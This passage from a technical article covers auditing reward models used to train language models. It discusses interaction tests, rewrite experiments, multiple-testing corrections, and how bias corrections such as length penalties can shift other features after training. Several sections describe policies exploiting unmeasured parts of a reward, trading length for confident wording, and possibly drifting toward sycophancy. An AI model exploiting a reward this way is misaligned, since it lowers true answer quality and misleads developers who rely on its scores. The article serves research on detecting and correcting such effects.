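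The test can miss small interactions. In simulations with 500 examples and a score of $x_1x_2$ plus noise, it detected the interaction 70% of the time when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.25, but only 8.5% of the time when the standard deviation was 0.5. The interaction accounted for about 6% of the variance at the lower noise level and about 2% at the higher. In an audit, any variation the features don't explain acts as noise, so small interactions are hard to confirm when the surrogate has low fidelity.

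Finer grids could help, but above about 30 points the covariance matrix becomes hard to estimate. Mentch and Hooker therefore project the $d_{ij}$ onto a few random directions, test those, and average the p-values over many projections. With a 10 × 10 grid, this raised the two detection rates to 93% and 31%. They also advise placing grid points near the training examples but not exactly on them, because overfitted trees can make an additive function appear to have interactions.

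A rejection may not identify which pair of features interacts. The test of total additivity covers the whole function, so any interaction between the features or groups being compared can cause a rejection. A test of partial additivity checks whether the score can be written as $F_1(x_1, x_3) + F_2(x_2, x_3)$, where $x_1$ is length, $x_2$ is bullets and $x_3$ is all other features. This form allows length and bullets each to interact with the topic but not with each other. Even this test rejects when the only interaction is a three-way one that includes both length and bullets.

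The test also describes the ensemble's average prediction, which may differ systematically from the true average score. Mentch and Hooker (2021), in *Bridging Breiman's Brook*, warn against confusing properties of an algorithm with properties of the process that produced the data, which in an audit is the reward model. For example, adding pure noise features can make a random forest more accurate, so a test can correctly show that those features help the forest even though they have no relation to the outcome.

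### Refitting on resampled prompts

These tests don't apply directly to boosted surrogates such as the EBM, because each boosted tree depends on the earlier ones. In *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines*, Fang, Tan and colleagues (2026) replaced the usual sum of trees with a moving average and derived confidence intervals for main effects from it. They note that standard EBMs rely on refitting to resampled data, which is computationally intensive and justified only heuristically. For interactions, *iLOCO* (2025) offers confidence intervals for any predictive model. It extends a measure of how much prediction error grows when a feature is left out, so it tests whether a pair helps prediction, not the interaction's shape.

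Refitting on resampled prompts is a useful stability check for pairwise terms. The auditor draws prompts at random with replacement, keeps all responses to each, and repeats the procedure, including the filter that selects feature pairs. After purifying every refit with the same weights, the auditor records how often the pair was selected and how much its double difference varied. Copies of a prompt have to stay together when the data are split for training and validation, or the surrogate will be validated on responses it was trained on.

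An interaction that appears in only 20 of 100 refits on resampled data, or often changes sign, doesn't belong in a report. One that appears in all 100 may still be false, because an interaction created by noisy ratings will appear in every refit.

### A two-by-two experiment on the text

To test whether the reward model itself responds to the combination, an auditor can write four versions of an answer to each prompt and score them all. For length and bullets, the double difference for prompt $i$ is

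$$D_i = r_i(\text{long, bulleted}) - r_i(\text{long, plain}) - r_i(\text{short, bulleted}) + r_i(\text{short, plain})$$

Anything that adds the same amount to the scores of all four versions cancels, such as a correct answer or a term that depends only on the prompt.

If the four versions have equal weight, the purified interaction is a quarter of the double difference. Writing $r_{11}$ for the long bulleted version, $r_{10}$ for the long plain one, $r_{01}$ for the short bulleted one and $r_{00}$ for the short plain one, the interaction for the long bulleted version is

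$$r_{11} - \frac{r_{11}+r_{10}}{2} - \frac{r_{11}+r_{01}}{2} + \frac{r_{11}+r_{10}+r_{01}+r_{00}}{4} = \frac{r_{11}-r_{10}-r_{01}+r_{00}}{4}$$

This is the same calculation as Mentch and Hooker's $d_{ij}$ on a 2 × 2 grid. In the earlier reward table, the double difference was 2 and the purified interaction was a quarter of that, 0.5. With unequal weights the factor is no longer a quarter, so the auditor should compare the experiment's result with the surrogate's double difference, preferably computed from the measured features of the rewritten answers.

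Suppose 400 prompts give an average double difference of 0.30 with a standard deviation of 2.0. The standard error is $2.0/\sqrt{400} = 0.10$, so the average is three standard errors from zero and the two-sided p-value is about 0.003. The purified interaction is 0.075 points. If a policy is trained on this score with a penalty strength of $\beta = 1$, training multiplies the odds of using bullets by a factor 1.35 times as large for long answers as for short ones.

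If the double differences are roughly Gaussian, 44% of them are negative even though their average is positive. Some of the variation across prompts comes from the rewriting, and some may be a real three-way interaction with the prompt. Generating the four versions several times for each prompt would separate the two, because differences between repetitions of the same prompt come only from the rewriting.

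### Testing many pairs

Ten features make 45 pairs. If none of them interacts and the auditor tests each at the 5% level, about two will look significant by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests, which lowers the threshold to $0.05/45 = 0.0011$. The result above, with a p-value of 0.003, is no longer significant. To pass, the average double difference has to be 3.26 standard errors from zero, which takes about 470 prompts if the average and the spread stay the same. With 470 prompts, the test would still miss a true double difference of 0.30 half the time. An 80% chance of detecting it takes about 750 prompts.

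Testing all 45 pairs takes 56 versions of the answer to each prompt, made up of one basic version, ten with one change and 45 with two. Using four separate versions for every pair would take 180. The tests share some answers, so they are not independent, but the Bonferroni correction remains valid.

An auditor can also test fewer pairs by using the surrogate to pick the five strongest interactions on one set of prompts, then testing only those on a fresh set with a threshold of 0.01. About 520 prompts then give an 80% chance of detecting a double difference of 0.30. The prompts must be new because selection favours pairs that looked strong by chance.

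The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict than Bonferroni. It limits the expected share of false findings among those reported, whereas Bonferroni limits the chance of reporting even one. It ranks the p-values and compares the $k$-th smallest of the 45 with $0.05k/45$. The limit for the third smallest is 0.0033, so a p-value of 0.003 would pass if at least two other pairs had smaller ones.

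### Why edits are imperfect

Adding bullets also changes length, which alone can produce a nonzero double difference. Suppose a reward model adds 0.5 points per 100 words and ignores bullets. Turning a 100-word answer into a list might add 10 words because each item repeats the subject, while a 300-word answer might grow by 60. The score then rises by 0.05 for the short answer and 0.30 for the long one, so the double difference is 0.25 even though the model has no interaction between bullets and length.

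The auditor can catch this by computing the double difference of the word counts, which here is $360 - 300 - 110 + 100 = 50$ words. This double difference should be close to zero, as should those of other features that the edit was not meant to change. Even then, equal changes in length cancel only if the effect of length is linear.

Rewriting also changes features unrelated to the instruction. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a film review full of typos that begins with a vowel, which a reward model scored at −7.6. When GPT-4o rewrote the review to start with a consonant, it also corrected the spelling, and the score rose to −5.6. When GPT-4o rewrote the new version to start with a vowel again, the score stayed at −5.6, so the opening vowel had no effect. Comparing only the original and the first rewrite would have wrongly attributed the two-point difference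 to the vowel.

RATE uses this double rewrite systematically. For a response that has the attribute, it compares the version with the attribute removed against a version with it removed and then restored:

$$\delta = r\big(\text{removed, then restored}\big) - r\big(\text{removed}\big)$$

In a double rewrite, both texts have passed through the rewriter, so changes such as corrected spelling and a more polished style cancel on average. Reber and colleagues tested this by adding typos only to reviews that began with a vowel. As they misspelled more words, the estimated effect of beginning with a vowel became more negative with a single rewrite but stayed near zero with a double rewrite. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost about $60.

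The same problem arises in a two-by-two experiment if the original answer serves as one of the four versions. If the original is the short, plain version and the rewriter corrects the spelling in the other three, raising each score by two points, the double difference is two points too low. The rewriter should therefore produce the fourth version too, by changing a feature of the original and then changing it back.

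Double rewriting corrects only for side effects that are the same whether the rewriter adds or removes the attribute. Reber and colleagues prove that their estimate, RATE, is unbiased if all side effects are of this kind and don't interact with anything else in the score. If adding bullets also adds words, the first assumption fails, because removing bullets tends to remove words. The second assumption rules out one kind of interaction, which is a concern when the audit is meant to detect interactions. RATE also estimates the effect of one attribute at a time, so the proof doesn't directly cover a double difference.

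Some edits make no sense. GPT-4o produced the phrase "annoyingly the same size" when asked to make a neutral question about folding clothes sound negative. Turning a one-sentence answer into a list is likely to work just as badly. An auditor should exclude prompts that don't suit the edit before seeing any scores.

### What published audits have tested

In the published experiment closest to a two-by-two test, described earlier, Wang, Zhang and colleagues deleted headers and bold text, list markers, or both. Other audits of reward models mostly make one change at a time.

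In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained language models to explain in words why a reward model prefers one response to another, for example because it answers the question directly. To check an explanation, they added the named behaviour to the lower-scoring response, which should raise its score, and removed it from the higher-scoring one, which should lower its score. They tested three reward models on 300 pairs of responses, with three explanations for each pair. After the language models were trained on the results of earlier edits, between 38% and 48% of their explanations passed both checks, compared with 35–38% of those written by GPT-4o without this training. If each edit were equally likely to raise or lower the score, 25% would pass by chance.

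Two language models gave the edits average ratings above 9 out of 10, but one of them had also written the edits. Such ratings can miss edits that change more than the intended attribute. For example, one response to the question "Why can cattle fly?" suggested that cattle have wings. To make it more direct, the rewriter added a sentence saying that cattle cannot fly, and the score rose by 2.7 points. That sentence also contradicted a factual error, so the gain may have little to do with directness. In the better response, the rewriter moved the answer from the beginning to the end without changing the facts, and the score fell by 1.3 points.

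RewardExplainer tests single changes, but comparing its two edits can hint at interactions. If a behaviour had a purely additive effect, adding it to one response and removing it from the other would change the scores by equal amounts. For a question about how many legs a MacBook has, adding a clarification of the context to the lower-scoring response raised its score by 5.6 points, while removing it from the better response lowered its score by only 0.3. Either the effect depends on the rest of the response or the edits were not equivalent. The comparison does not identify a second feature in either case.

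In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) point out that edits rarely leave a response exactly equivalent; for example, quotation marks around an answer might reasonably count as worse style. They applied 28 kinds of edit, most of them to both responses in a pair, and checked whether the reward model still ranked the better one higher. On chat prompts, the edits lowered a conventionally trained reward model's accuracy from 93.6% to 78.3%.

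Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Auditor*, turned this approach into a statistical test. They tested 26 reward models with ten kinds of edit, five to the prompt, such as typos, and five to the responses, such as translation. For each pair they computed the confidence $\sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$ before and after the edit. To get a p-value, they repeatedly flipped the signs of the changes in confidence at random and counted how often the result was as extreme as the real one. They corrected for the number of edits with a version of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. On chat prompts, 21 of the 26 models failed to keep their confidence across both groups of edits, and synonyms and translation did the most damage.

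The sign-flipping test works equally well for double differences. It assumes that, without an interaction, positive and negative values of the same size are equally likely. The values don't have to be Gaussian, and Zang and colleagues found that changes in confidence often aren't. With $B$ random flips, the smallest possible p-value is $1/(B+1)$, so a threshold of 0.0011 needs at least about 900 flips and preferably many more.

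Both studies detect a kind of interaction. If an edit added the same amount to both scores, the gap between them wouldn't change, and neither would the confidence or the ranking. A drop therefore means that the edit interacts with whatever distinguishes the two responses, or that it changed one response more than the other. An auditor can't tell from the drop which two features interact.

One of the ten edits in *Reward Auditor* is a combination, since it translates the responses and also expands them into structured Markdown. Zang and colleagues report it separately, without computing a double difference. The table gives the loss of confidence, divided by its standard deviation, for four of the models:

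| Reward model | Structure only | Translation only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1 | 0.01 | 0.55 | 0.13 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | −0.11 | 0.74 | 0.05 |
| internlm2-20b-reward | 0.00 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct-v1.0 | 0.91 | 0.46 | 0.70 |

In 20 of the 26 models, translation did less damage when combined with the added structure than alone. This suggests an interaction between language and format but can't establish one, because each column has its own standard deviation and confidence is a nonlinear function of the scores. Subtracting the columns therefore doesn't give a double difference in the score. Anyone with the raw scores could compute that double difference directly.

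### What a failed test shows

A double difference near zero doesn't necessarily refute the surrogate, because the experiment may have had too little power. Suppose the estimate is 0.05 with a standard error of 0.10, so the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.15 to 0.25. If the surrogate predicted 0.20, the result is compatible with both the prediction and no interaction. An 80% chance of detecting 0.20 requires about 785 prompts, given a standard deviation of 2.0 and a single test at the 5% level. If the surrogate predicted 0.80, the interval rules it out, and more prompts are unlikely to change that.

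The edits may also have failed to create the intended combination. The rewriter might have shortened the long bulleted version, which measuring the features again in all four versions would reveal. It might also have broken an argument into fragments, so that a loss of coherence cancelled a real bonus for lists. A judge's ratings of coherence might reveal this. The auditor can also score the same rewritten answers with a formula that contains a planted interaction. If the experiment doesn't recover the planted interaction, it couldn't have found one in the reward model either.

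If an experiment with enough power and sound edits doesn't reproduce the surrogate's interaction, the interaction is probably an artefact. An unmeasured feature such as thoroughness, an error in a rating, or a main-effect curve that is too stiff can produce such an artefact. Adding a rating of the suspected feature and refitting the surrogate may make the interaction disappear. Until then, the interaction can still help predict how the reward model scores ordinary responses, but the auditor shouldn't report that the reward model rewards the combination.

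## Does the decomposition survive training against the reward?

Training a policy changes which responses it writes, though the score of each response stays the same. Main effects and interactions are averages over responses, so they change too. In the earlier reward table, bullets add 1 point to a short answer and 3 to a long one. If half of the answers are long, the average gain is 2 points. If training makes 90% of answers long, and half the answers of each length still have bullets, the average gain rises to 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8 points.

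| | 50% long | 90% long |
|---|---|---|
| Average gain from length | 2 | 2 |
| Average gain from bullets | 2 | 2.8 |
| Double difference | 2 | 2 |
| Length's share of variance | 44% | 15% |
| Bullets' share of variance | 44% | 81% |
| Interaction's share of variance | 11% | 4% |

An auditor would conclude from the first column that length and bullets matter equally, and from the second that bullets matter five times as much as length. The double difference stays at 2 for any mix of answers.

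### Where training takes the policy

With a penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from the starting model, the optimal policy multiplies each response's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) calls this exponential tilting. Judging a reward model by the policy it produces is then a prediction problem in which high-scoring responses get exponentially more weight.

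If the four kinds of answer start out equally common and $\beta = 1$, the share of long bulleted answers grows from 25% to 89%. Length and bullets are independent before training and have a correlation of 0.22 afterwards. They would stay independent if the score had no interaction.

Fidelity can fall as well, even if the surrogate describes its own features perfectly. Suppose properties outside the features add Gaussian variation to the score, with variance 0.75 and unrelated to length or bullets. Before training, the features account for a variance of 2.25, so fidelity is 0.75. After training, most answers are alike in length and format, so the features account for a variance of only 0.95 and fidelity drops to 0.56. The policy can also exploit what the surrogate leaves unexplained. In this example its average score rises by 2.9 points, of which 0.75 come from properties the audit never measured.

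An auditor can partly estimate how training will change the decomposition by weighting the starting model's responses by $e^{r/\beta}$ within each prompt. *Reward Bias Substitution* warns that this estimate becomes unreliable when the trained policy concentrates on responses the starting model rarely writes. For Gaussian scores with standard deviation $s$, a weighted sample of $n$ responses is about as informative as $n\,e^{-s^2/\beta^2}$ unweighted ones. If $n$ is 10,000, that is about 3,700 responses when $s = \beta$ and about one when $s = 3\beta$.

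### Correcting one feature

Developers who find an unwanted main effect often subtract it from the score. *Reward Bias Substitution* analyses what can happen when they then train a policy on the corrected score. It defines a score's linear reliance on features $z$ as the coefficients of its projection onto them over an audit distribution:

$$g = \big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{audit}}[z z^\top]\big)^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{audit}}[z\,r], \qquad r' = r - g_i z_i$$

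The first formula gives the slopes of the best linear surrogate, without curves or interactions. The second is the standard correction for feature $i$, for instance length. On the audit distribution, it sets the reliance on length to exactly zero and leaves the other reliances unchanged, so a check for length bias on the same data will pass by construction.

To classify the outcome, one compares a policy trained on the corrected score with one trained on the original. The class depends on the change in true reward (what developers actually want) and on the averages of the other spurious features. A feature is spurious if the expected true reward doesn't depend on it, given the prompt and the other features.

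| True reward | Other spurious features unchanged | Another spurious feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | Silent non-op | Neutral bias substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful bias substitution |

A separate label, audit-distribution sensitivity, applies when the same correction lands in different classes depending on which data the developers used to estimate it.

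### Why fixed responses can't settle the outcome

The paper's main theorem covers every score computable from a fixed audit distribution, including ranking accuracy, win rates and linear reliance. For any $\beta$, there are four situations in which each such score has the same value, even if it uses the true reward, but the trained policies fall into four different classes.

The proof uses three features, which we can call length, confidence and accuracy. The true reward is accuracy, and the reward model's score is the sum of all three. In the audit data the features are independent standard Gaussians. The four situations differ only in the starting policy, whose responses have different correlations between features. For a linear score with slopes $c$, the optimal policy's average features are $\Sigma c/\beta$, where $\Sigma$ is the starting policy's covariance matrix. Removing length from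 the score therefore lowers the average of every other feature by its covariance with length, divided by $\beta$. With $\beta = 1$:

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with accuracy | Change in confidence | Change in accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Successful mitigation |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.5 | −0.25 | Harmful substitution |
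| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

"Substitution" is a loose name for the third row, because confidence falls there, but the definition counts a change in either direction. If the correlation between length and confidence were −0.5, confidence would rise by 0.5 instead and the proof would still hold.

The theorem assumes that the policy reaches the exact optimum of the penalised objective, that no feature is redundant, and that each feature can vary while the others stay fixed. Scores and features must also be bounded under the starting policy, so the proof cuts off the Gaussian tails at a large distance. The audit responses must not come from the starting policy, because the auditor could then use the weighting described above.

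Purified terms and fidelity on an audit set are also scores of this kind. The reward model is exactly additive in all four situations, so a functional ANOVA would have a fidelity of 1 in each and still couldn't distinguish them. An auditor also needs to know how features are correlated in the starting policy's responses, and can measure this by sampling from that policy.

The theorem shows that audit scores can fail, but it doesn't show that they usually do. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites an experiment by Wen and colleagues with ten reward models trained on different amounts of label noise. The models' benchmark accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with results under best-of-N selection and 0.61 with results under PPO.

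According to a second theorem, the class can be identified from the trained policies' responses before and after the correction. This is almost true by definition, since the classes consist of changes in those responses. The theorem also requires the true reward and a complete list of spurious features, and developers have neither.

### A length penalty in practice

To test for substitution in real training, the researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against a Skywork reward model on UltraFeedback prompts. They used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares several responses to each prompt (four in this case) and reinforces the better ones. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens from each response's score. They trained with four random seeds per penalty, for 600 steps per run.

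| | Untrained | No penalty | Penalty 4 | Penalty 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy, multiple choice (MMLU) | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Accuracy, open questions (TriviaQA) | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| ROC-AUC of confidence for correctness | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

The penalty shortened responses as intended, but the policy became more confident and less accurate on open questions. Training without a penalty caused neither change, so the penalty is responsible. A test of whether the model abandons correct answers when users push back showed no consistent trend.

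The researchers classify the result at the higher penalty as harmful substitution, arguing that reward models favour confident wording and that a length penalty removes hedging. The numbers fit the definition but are weaker evidence that training rewarded the policy for confidence. The gap between confidence and accuracy widened by 0.19, and 0.15 of that came from lost accuracy. The researchers did not measure whether the score depended more on confidence in the trained policy's responses. The accuracy estimate at the higher penalty is also imprecise (95% interval 0.29 to 0.52), and the experiment covers one policy, one reward model and one set of prompts.

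An auditor could test the explanation more directly by rewriting each of the trained policy's answers in four versions, short or long and hedged or confident, and scoring them with the reward model. If confident wording raised the score at both lengths, the reward would have favored dropping the hedges.

### Which biases yield to simple corrections

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) looked for biases in five reward models, three of them from the Skywork series. A simple correction reduced biases related to length, expressions of uncertainty and the position of an answer, but not sycophancy or a preference for the writing style of particular language models.

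Their correction acts on the reward model's internal state $h$ at the last token. For length, they average $h$ over verbose correct answers and over concise correct answers to the same questions, take the difference, and scale it to a unit vector $p$. They then remove this direction:

$$h' = h - (p^\top h)\,p$$

If the last layer computes the score as $w^\top h$, this subtracts $(w^\top p)(p^\top h)$, a linear main effect of one internal feature.

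The length test used school mathematics problems, with correct answers averaging 171 words, incorrect ones 184, and padded correct ones 477. An older model based on DeBERTa scored padded answers higher. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove a bias towards length, had the opposite bias and were more likely to score a wrong answer above the correct one when the correct one was padded. The correction narrowed the gap in both cases.

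To test how the models treat uncertainty, Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before the answer. When the correct answer was hedged, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. After the correction, the models preferred direct answers on questions they ranked correctly and hedged answers on those they got wrong. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 did not fall significantly.

Fein and colleagues suggest that the resistant biases depend on context in ways a single direction can't capture. Sycophancy may be an interaction between agreement and the user's correctness. Agreement is harmful when the user is wrong, but subtracting its main effect would also penalise appropriate agreement with users who are right. A surrogate with a pairwise term for the two features could represent the difference, although nobody appears to have tried this as a correction.

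*Reward Bias Substitution*, which shares three authors with this work, compared the internal correction with a published calibration method that fits a smooth curve of score against length and subtracts it. For each prompt, a small Llama model wrote 64 candidates and the reward model picked the one it scored highest. The table shows the average correlation between score and length within a prompt on AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions. The length-adjusted win rates compare the selected answers with those the uncorrected model selected.

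| Reward model | Correlation before | After curve | After internal correction | Win rate, curve | Win rate, internal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.048 | 0.005 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 0.087 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | 0.032 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | 0.041 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

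The curve reduced the average size of the correlation from 0.316 to 0.037 across all prompts pooled, but increased it from 0.103 to 0.116 within prompts, where selection takes place. A drifting policy can't explain this, because the same small Llama model wrote the responses for fitting and testing. The main problem is pooling, and fitting the curve to differences within prompts would probably avoid much of it. The AllenAI result raises a separate concern, because the selected answers got worse even though the internal correction brought the within-prompt correlation close to zero.

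Fixed benchmarks can reveal some side effects if the results are detailed enough. Wang and colleagues reweighted training pairs to reduce a reward model's dependence on style. Accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6% on pairs where style favoured the wrong answer, but fell from 87.6% to 73.6% on pairs where style favoured the right answer. Performance also collapsed on harmless requests that resembled unsafe ones, and they traced much of this to a small group of training pairs. They did not train a policy on the resulting reward model.

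### What 30 published corrections measured

*Reward Bias Substitution* surveyed 30 works on correcting biases in preference learning. In five of them, the true reward fell in at least one setting, though the evidence for two of these comes from the best-of-64 comparison above. Another 12 reported that the trained or selected responses improved, but didn't track enough other features to rule out substitution. The remaining 13 didn't isolate the correction's effect on a policy. None of the 30 measured confidence in a policy's responses.

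An effect can return after training, as happened with one of the surveyed methods. Direct preference optimization trains a policy without a separate reward model, but the policy's probabilities imply a reward. Ryan Park and colleagues found in 2024 that this implied reward correlated only weakly with length on preference data like that used in training, but substantially on the trained policy's own responses. A length penalty shortened the responses, but in 11 of 12 settings length still explained 19–37% of the variance in their implied reward.

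### Curves and interactions

Pairwise terms create a problem that the linear theory leaves out. If a score is exactly linear in its features, its linear reliance is the same on every distribution where no feature is redundant. If the score includes an interaction, a main effect that a developer has removed can come back when the distribution changes.

Suppose a developer purifies the reward table with equal weights and subtracts the main effect of bullets, which is +1 with bullets and −1 without. The corrected scores are:

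| | Plain | Bulleted | Gain from bullets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Long | 2 | 3 | +1 |

The average gain from bullets is now zero, so the correction passes the audit. Length still raises the score, so training makes answers longer. Once 90% of the answers are long, bullets again add 0.8 points on average.

A curved main effect has similar consequences. *Reward Bias Substitution* gives an example in which the score has a squared length term. The reward model and starting policy stay the same, and only the length of the audit responses changes. When the audit responses had the same average length as the starting policy's, the estimated slope was 1.0, and subtracting the fitted linear effect lowered the true reward by 0.10. When they were 1.5 standard deviations shorter on average, the slope was −1.4, and subtracting the effect raised the true reward by 0.14.

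Much of the framework still applies to purified terms. The outcome classes depend only on what the policies do, so they cover any kind of correction. The impossibility theorem also holds, because a linear score is a special case of a pairwise one. When the decomposition is unique, subtracting one purified term leaves the others unchanged on the same distribution, as with linear terms.

The formula $\Sigma c/\beta$ predicts how the policy will shift only when the score is linear, so a score with interactions needs a new argument. Let length $l$ and confidence $k$ be independent standard Gaussians under the starting policy, with a score of $r = l + k + lk$ and $\beta = 2$. The product term gives $l$ and $k$ a correlation of 0.5 in the trained policy, and removing the linear term $l$ from the score lowers average confidence from 1 to 0.67. The linear formula would predict no change in confidence,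 because the two features are uncorrelated under the starting policy. An interaction can therefore make a correction to one feature affect another, even when the two are initially uncorrelated.

### Auditing the policy's own responses

The remedy is to repeat the audit on responses that the reward model has helped to select. An auditor could proceed as follows:

1. Generate responses by best-of-N selection or a short training run, with the original score and with the corrected one. Use at least two starting policies from different model families.
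2. Compare the averages of all measured features, including those the correction did not target. *Reward Bias Substitution* recommends at least length, confidence and sycophancy.
3. Apply the old surrogate to the new responses without refitting it, and measure its fidelity within prompts.
4. Purify its terms again with the new feature frequencies, then fit a new surrogate and compare.
5. Measure quality with human ratings, an answer key or a judge that doesn't share the reward model's criteria.

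The third and fourth steps separate two kinds of change. If the old surrogate still predicts the scores well, its description of the reward model remains valid and only the weights have changed, so purifying again is enough. If its errors have grown, the policy's responses probably contain feature combinations the original data didn't cover, or properties the features don't measure. The auditor should look at the size of the errors as well as fidelity, since fidelity can fall just because responses have become more alike. Checking how much of the rise in average score the surrogate predicts also helps. In the example with 0.75 points from unmeasured properties, it would predict 2.2 of the 2.9.

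Tracking several features matters because they are often linked. *Reward Bias Substitution* analysed 14,375 responses by eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after accounting for the model and the prompt. A length penalty could favour endorsement. However, the link between length and endorsement is only a correlation, and sycophancy did not clearly increase in the GRPO experiment.

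If the true reward falls, developers can try subtracting only part of the effect. If a partial subtraction improves the true reward, the full subtraction went too far. If none does, the subtraction probably removed something useful.

Where answers can be checked, this kind of audit can run throughout training. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) used a judge's estimated probability that an answer is correct as the reward, and compared it with an answer key on all 25,600 responses from each training run. The average gap between estimated probability and accuracy was 0.074, compared with 0.141 for a more conventional judge, and the average reward never exceeded the policy's true accuracy. A reward can therefore stay accurate as the policy changes. Helpfulness and tone have no answer key, so auditors would need fresh human ratings of the policy's responses.
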